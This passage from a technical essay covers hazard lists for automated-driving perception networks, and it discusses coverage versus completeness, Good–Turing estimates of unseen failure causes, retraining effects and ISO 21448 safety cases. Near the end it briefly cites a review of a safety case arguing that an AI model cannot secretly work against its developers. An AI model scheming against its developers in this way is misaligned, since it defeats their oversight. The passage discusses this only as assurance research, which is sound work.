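| Evidence for the weakness | Extra dusk images raised detection at dusk to 88%, but the same number of daylight images raised it only to 62% |
| Network version | 4.2, with five training runs for comparison |
| Test | The 200 simulated dusk scenes and 300 real dusk photographs kept out of training, repeated for each new version |

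The test includes real photographs because synthetic images can look realistic to people but differ from real ones in ways that matter to a network, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* warns. The entry still needs a pass mark. The paper notes that engineers often cannot derive such thresholds analytically. Here, the engineer could estimate how often the car will meet cyclists at dusk and how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate.

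An expert could have listed the scene condition before anyone trained the detector. Counting the training images could also have revealed the shortage of dusk images before training. The Bosch paper recommends that developers specify the variations that matter and count how often each appears in the data. Someone with access to the training set can therefore list some learned causes in advance. To find gaps that nobody thought to specify, the paper adds a second step, using another network to compress each image into a few numbers and then searching those numbers for missing regions. Such a gap may have no obvious description in words.

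The entry also does not specify which learned features failed. The detector may rely on the bicycle's wheels, the outline of the rider or some pattern that no one would recognise, and the retraining experiment cannot distinguish between them. If a failure depends on scattered pixels, the engineer might have no learned weakness to write down. Leaving the field blank would then be better than writing "incorrect interpretation of camera data", because a blank shows that the cause is still unknown.

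Molloy and McDermid compare this with aviation, where engineers keep hazard lists for standard functions and add to them when a design changes. The Airbus A380 has steerable landing-gear wheels, so its list needs an entry for landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. A car's detector may change much more often than landing gear because manufacturers can send new software to cars overnight, so someone has to repeat the dusk test before each update that includes a retrained network.

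## Judging whether a hazard list is complete

An engineer who repeats the dusk test before each update will learn whether the new version still misses cyclists in low light, but not whether there are hazards that nobody has listed. An assessor, who decides whether the evidence for a car's safety is good enough, therefore needs to know both how many of the listed hazards the tests include (coverage) and whether the list lacks any relevant hazard (completeness). People often present coverage as if it established completeness.

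### How much of the list a test set contains

In their stereo vision study, Zendel and colleagues measured coverage by counting how many of the 289 relevant hazards appeared in each of the three test sets.

| Test set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has more than eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, so collecting more pictures of the same kind may add little. The hazard counts for the three sets add up to 167, so at least 122 of the 289 hazards appear in none of them. According to the team, all three sets lack many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor. Most of the hazards the team found in them concern overexposure, underexposure, little texture and occlusion.

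These percentages depend on the list as much as on the images. The experts could not decide whether another 106 entries applied. If all of them did, KITTI's coverage would fall from 26% to 19%. Deleting the 213 relevant entries that KITTI lacks would raise its coverage to 100% without adding any images. Adding a newly discovered hazard to the list lowers coverage, even though the engineers now know more.

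Zendel and colleagues call the share of relevant hazards that a test set contains "a measure of completeness". This measures the test set against the hazard list, not the completeness of the list itself. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) uses "completeness" for a third property, whether driving data are free of missing values, such as gaps in the recorded paths of other vehicles. An assessor therefore has to check which meaning applies when a dataset is described as "complete".

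A team that found an image for every one of the 289 entries would have 100% coverage, but the list could still be missing hazards, because the team would have searched only for hazards already on it. If nobody had thought of a van wrapped in a photograph of a forest, for example, the team would not have looked for an image of one, and coverage would still be 100%.

A test set that covers every hazard on the list can also miss a detector's weakness to one of them. If the detector fails on 20% of the images with a certain hazard, a single image has a one in five chance of exposing the weakness. Seeing at least one failure with 95% probability requires 14 such images, because 0.8<sup>14</sup> is about 0.04.

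### What a guideword analysis can guarantee

Analysts who use HAZOP can guarantee that they considered every combination in their model. CV-HAZOP has 884 combinations, and an assessor can check all of them in the published file.

The guarantee covers only the model. Overlooking one parameter leaves out 17 combinations. The team had to add receiver parameters for lidar, which suggests that a parameter set that suits one sensor may be too small for another.

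Analysts can also consider a combination without finding everything it could mean. "More particles" yielded two hazards, and it may have a third meaning that no one thought of. Since the analysts worked separately before comparing results, an assessor could estimate how many hazards they all missed, the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one analyst finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the second analyst has found 60% of the first one's hazards. If she has also found 60% of all hazards, there are 30/0.6 = 50, of which the two have found 46. This estimate will usually be too low, because analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards.

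### Combinations of hazards

The checklist treats hazards one at a time, but failures often need two or more conditions at once. The 289 relevant entries form 289 × 288 / 2 = 41,616 pairs and almost four million groups of three. KITTI contains 76 of these hazards, so it could cover at most 2,850 of the pairs, or 7%, and only if every pair of those 76 appeared together in some image.

Many pairs of hazards are impossible or harmless, so not all of them need testing. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes k-projection coverage, which counts how many combinations of any k labelled conditions a test set contains. For example, the WildDash benchmark has ten hazard clusters, each with three severities. These form 45 pairs of clusters with 9 combinations each, or 405 combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen images could contain them all.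 The measure can also be used to identify images worth collecting. Because these might include unlikely scenes, such as sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, Sahu and Carlan advise engineers to filter them by how likely the scene is and how hard it would be to photograph.

A test set that covers every pair of conditions may still lack a particular combination of three, such as darkness, rain and a smeared windscreen. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that many possible inputs remain untested even after engineers extend a test set this way, and that there is no guarantee of how the system will behave on them. They recommend monitoring for unfamiliar inputs while the system is running.

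*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how quickly gaps in coverage grow as more features are considered. The study simulated 1,104 hours of driving, divided it into 113,767 segments and classified these by what happened in them. The segments covered over 90% of the relevant classes for pedestrian-related features alone, but when all features were combined, 3,702 classes never appeared, which was too many to examine in detail. Overtaking occurred in only 0.25% of the segments, about 284, so combinations of overtaking with other rare events would seldom come up. A developer could accurately report only the pedestrian figure, but a reader could easily take it to apply to the whole dataset.

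### Estimating the share of failures with unseen causes

Nobody can count the hazards missing from a list, but an engineer can use a record of failures and their causes to estimate how often the missing hazards will cause failures. The statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method, called Good–Turing estimation, while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War (*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, 2022).

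Suppose the engineer has collected 2,000 independent failures of one network and assigned a cause to each, and that 40 causes occurred exactly once. With n for the number of failures and f₁ for the number of causes seen once, the estimated chance that the next failure has a cause not yet in her record is:

f₁ / n = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

To see why, suppose she picks one of the 2,000 failures at random and checks whether its cause appears among the other 1,999. It will be absent only if she has picked one of the 40 failures whose cause occurred once, and the chance of that is 40 in 2,000. The next failure she collects will be no different in kind from the one she picked, so its cause has about the same chance of being new.

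The algebra gives the same result. If cause i is behind a share p<sub>i</sub> of all failures, the probability that it occurs exactly once in n failures is n·p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Adding this up over all causes and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>

This is also the average share of failures whose causes are still unseen after n − 1 failures. The only error in the average is that it applies to 1,999 failures instead of 2,000.

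A single record can still be unrepresentative by chance. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper on why language models invent facts, cites a bound that holds for any distribution of failures among causes. With n failures, the probability that the true unseen share exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e<sup>−ε²n</sup>. For 2,000 failures, this allows up to a 5% chance that the true share is 3.9 percentage points or more above its average. Narrowing that margin to 1 point would take about 30,000 failures. The bound is probably pessimistic because it must cover the worst case, but "a few per cent" describes the result more fairly than "2.0%".

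The estimated 2% is a share of future failures, not of images or of entries on the list. A cause behind 1% of failures would almost certainly have appeared among the 2,000 recorded, while one behind 0.15% has a 5% chance of being absent. The missing 2% therefore probably comes from a dozen or more rare causes, and no single new entry will remove most of it. The estimate also does not account for harm, so a rare cause that makes the detector miss children counts no more than an equally rare one that makes it miss traffic cones.

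If the engineer started with a hazard catalogue, it may already list some causes that are new to her record. Suppose that, before testing began, the catalogue listed 30 of the 40 causes she saw only once. If she again removes one failure at random, the chance that its cause appears in neither the remaining record nor the original catalogue is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. The drop from 2% to 0.5% is a fair measure of how much the experts' foresight helped with this network.

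### Related methods from software and traffic research

Software testers have used the same estimate for years. *STADS* (2018) compares a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of test inputs, to an ecologist looking for new species, where a species might be a path through the program. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has exposed an error so far, the chance that the next one does is at most the chance that it discovers a new species, because an input that exposes an error would itself be a discovery.

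The upper bound doesn't apply to perception if the species are conditions in the scene. A network can miss a pedestrian on a clear day on a familiar road, in conditions the engineer has seen thousands of times. She can apply the estimate to the causes of failures she has observed, but finding no new weather in her recordings does not limit how often the network will fail.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, use a neural network to sort recordings of motorway traffic into categories, because experts' predefined labels cannot reveal scenarios that the labels do not cover. They then add an imaginary category with a chosen probability and calculate how much data they would need to see every category at least once, with a given certainty. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after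 people who collect coupons until they have the whole set.

If the imaginary category has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent recordings is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 recordings reduce that chance to 5%, so the researcher can be fairly confident of having seen any particular category that is at least this common. But a hundred categories that each occur once in 10,000 recordings would together make up 1% of traffic, and most of them would probably be missing from the data. Good–Turing estimation complements this calculation by estimating the combined share of traffic in the missing categories. The categories here describe how vehicles move, not how they look to a camera, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of categories.

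### What the Good–Turing estimate assumes

The reliability of the 2% estimate depends on how the engineer collects failures and names their causes. Failures from the same drive are rarely independent, so she should count encounters with a hazard, not frames. If each encounter with a rare hazard lasts three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, counting frames makes each of her 40 rare causes appear 30 times. None then appears exactly once, so the estimate falls to 0%, although she has learned nothing more about the network. The encounters should also come from the roads and weather in which the car will operate, because failures from a test set full of difficult scenes only support an estimate for that test set.

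How she names causes matters just as much. If she files every failure under "environment", no cause occurs only once and the estimate is 0%. If she describes each failure so precisely that no two share a cause, the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrates the effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Defining one state for each activity the wearers performed gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. With more states, a larger share of the same data fell into states with few examples.

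When the team divides the data still more finely, it reports that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. It found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and takes the match as evidence that the problem is general. However, the calculation gives each state its observed share of the data, so states that never occurred get zero probability. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the researchers divided their data rather than how much they had not seen. Sorting 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis will leave most codes with very few patients in any hospital.

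An engineer should settle the names of the causes before counting them, giving two causes separate names only if they call for different tests or remedies. A second person should also assign causes to a sample of the failures. If the two people often disagree, the count of single causes partly reflects how they use words.

She also has to account for failures with no assigned cause. Suppose there were 2,300 failures in total and she could explain only 2,000 of them. If each of the other 300 had a different new cause, the estimate would be 340/2,300, or 15%. If all 300 came from causes already in the record, it would be at most 2%. Failures that depend on scattered pixels are especially likely to be among the 300, because there may be no words for their cause. Leaving the unexplained failures out therefore makes the list look most complete for the kinds of failure that physical descriptions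 capture worst.

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to use unexplained cases to check whether a list is missing conditions. The method applies a statistical test to each scene and compares the number of unusual results with the number expected by chance. With 10,000 scenes and a significance level of 1%, chance would produce about 100. If there are 160, the method attributes the excess of roughly 60 to some triggering condition, which may not be on the list yet. The test cannot identify which of the 160 scenes make up the excess. The method also assumes that a condition caused the excess, but the cause could be a weakness that isn't tied to any single condition the scenes share.

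### Searches that stop finding new causes

A hazard list can be incomplete even if the last 5,000 tests have revealed nothing new. Many developers judge a list by whether further testing adds to it, and *See the Forest, not Trees* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2024) shows why this can be a mistake.

One study prepared 1,988 ways of altering an image for each of eight networks. Forty-four came from earlier research, such as blur, rotation, fog and the styles of various paintings. The other 1,944 came from image-generating models, which can, for example, turn an animal's head or open its mouth. The researchers had confirmed beforehand that every transformation could make the network fail, so they knew how many weaknesses there were to find. Earlier studies had usually used fewer than ten transformations.

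The search started with 500 images and repeated these steps:

1. Pick an image and a transformation, and alter the image.
2. If the network's answer changes, record a failure.
3. If it doesn't change, but the altered image scores well on some measure of progress (for example, it activates new parts of the network), keep the altered image as a new starting point.

The search kept producing failures, but more and more of them came from transformations that had already caused some. Even after 10,000 rounds, it had not found all the weaknesses, although the rate of new ones approached zero. Images that are good starting points for one transformation tend to lead to more failures of the same kind. The number of failures was also a poor measure of how much the search had explored, since it found at least as many with a handful of transformations as with hundreds.

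An engineer who applied Good–Turing estimation to this search over altered images would probably get a low estimate of the chance of finding a new hazard. The estimate would be right for more searching of the same kind but wrong for the network in use, because the altered images were neither independent nor typical of what a camera sees.

Yuan and colleagues fixed this by trying only transformations that had not yet caused a failure. The search then found every weakness, in most cases averaging fewer than two attempts per transformation. Similarly, an engineer who has confirmed a weakness to glare, for example, can move to the next entry on the hazard list instead of collecting hundreds more glare failures.

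Here, finding every weakness means finding only the 1,988 that the researchers prepared. Their image generators learned from the same kind of data as the networks, and the researchers note that a generator trained only on faces turned to the left could not turn one to the right. The transformations also have no written descriptions, so someone would have to look at each one and name it before it could go on a hazard list.

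### What happens to a list when the network changes

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the next failure is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Retraining breaks this assumption, even when it only removes failures. Suppose unseen causes account for 2% of failures, and retraining eliminates the three most common causes, which account for 60%, and changes nothing else. Failures from unseen causes are then as frequent per kilometre as before, but they make up 0.02/0.40 = 5% of the total.

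Retraining can also make networks more fragile to some transformations. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their eight networks on the failures that the search had found, which is the usual repair. The overall error on those images fell, but all eight networks became more fragile to about 30% of the transformations, which had produced few failures in the search and so carried little weight in the fine-tuning. For the transformation that did the most damage to each network, the share of altered images that caused a failure rose from 81% to 93% on average. When the researchers gave each transformation equal weight in training, that share fell to 62%, and the networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images.

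An engineer who retests only the entries on which the old version failed would miss such a change, so she also has to repeat the tests that the old version passed. Running the stored 2,000 failures through the new network helps check the repair, but it can't produce a new estimate because it leaves out every image that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For a new estimate, she needs a fresh sample of failures from the new version.

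The scene conditions on the list survive retraining, since glare and dusk are the same for every version. ISO 21448 contains a formula that separates the two parts, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the trigger × probability of the behaviour, given the trigger

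Suppose a car meets an unlit cyclist at dusk once every 1,000 kilometres. A detector that misses 40% of these cyclists has 0.4 misses per 1,000 kilometres, and a retrained version that misses 12% has 0.12. The frequency of such cyclists depends on the roads, so the engineer can keep that figure and measure only the new miss rate. If she establishes each factor with 97.5% confidence, the product holds with at least 95% confidence. Where the factors depend on the system, Betschinske and colleagues found no established method for adjusting values from earlier versions. This calculation covers only triggers that somebody has listed.

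### Unknown hazards in standards and safety cases

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to provide evidence on known hazardous scenarios and, separately, evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. It does not require them to prove that their hazard list is complete. For unknown scenarios, it recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets of cars over long periods.

The basic calculation for such a test gives the distance that a car must drive without a single instance of the hazardous behaviour:

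distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous events, and α is the accepted chance that a car with a higher rate passes by luck. With A at one event per million kilometres and α at 5%, the car must drive 3 million kilometres without a hazardous event. The test counts events whatever their cause, so it needs no hazard list. If a hazardous event occurs, the car fails, and if the event is serious enough, the manufacturer has to change the system and restart the test. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of shortening the test, including simulation and selected scenarios, and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

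A hazard list can't replace these kilometres, which don't explain why a car fails. Manufacturers combine both in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example for perception. It calculates the safety margin for one saved training state of the network, leaving out the evidence for two of ten categories of conditions because the system's specification excludes them. It also assumes that every hazardous misperception leads to a crash, and it requires a human safety expert to review the result. The example openly excludes known weaknesses instead of claiming to have removed them, but someone then has to ensure that the car does not operate in the excluded conditions.

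Recent work on safety cases for general AI models also addresses remaining doubts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) holds that some risks will always remain, that developers should document everything they did about them, and that a named risk owner should decide whether to accept them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers check whether the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk behind each remaining doubt. The safety case it examined, which argues that a model is incapable of secretly working against its developers, identified doubts but did not quantify them or explain why they were acceptable.

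The remaining doubt about a hazard list is which entries are missing. An estimate of the missing share, such as 2%, gives the risk owner a number to accept or refuse, but deciding whether it is low enough is still a matter of judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0, a widely discussed method for building safety cases, does not explain how to do the risk assessment used to accept such doubts.

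### Wording the claim

An assessor mostly sees the list through the manufacturer's one-sentence description of it, so the wording matters. A claim about a physical list should name the model and the guidewords and distinguish coverage from completeness. A claim about a two-part list, which pairs each scene condition with a learned weakness, should also name the network version.

| List | Claim | Verdict |
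|---|---|---|
| Physical | "The list contains every cause of perception failure." | Reject: nobody can check for parameters that the model lacks, and the list omits learned causes |
| Physical | "Our test set covers all visual hazards." | Reject unless it says "all entries on this list" and gives the number of images for each |
| Physical | "Analysts examined all 884 combinations of 52 parameters and 17 guidewords. Experts judged 289 entries relevant to our task and could not decide on 106. The test set contains 76 of the 289. We did not test pairs systematically." | Accept as a description of the work, not as evidence of safety |
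| Two-part | "Testing no longer finds new weaknesses, so the list is complete." | Reject: the search may have stalled |
| Two-part | "Version 4.3 is a minor update, so the list for version 4.2 still applies." | Reject for the learned weaknesses until someone has repeated the tests; the scene conditions still apply |
| Two-part | "Among 2,000 independent failures of version 4.2 within its specification, 40 causes occurred once. We expect a few per cent of this version's further failures to have a cause not yet recorded. We could not explain another 300 failures." | Accept if the method of sampling and naming is documented |

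The last claim is more useful when combined with an overall failure rate. Dong and colleagues state such a rate, with a level of confidence, for a fixed, trained network. If version 4.2 fails in one encounter in 1,000 and 2% of its failures have unrecorded causes, a car will meet one of these failures about once in 50,000 encounters. Counting the 300 unexplained failures could make that rate several times higher. An assessor can compare this range with the risk the rest of the car can tolerate. The manufacturer has to recalculate the range for version 4.3.
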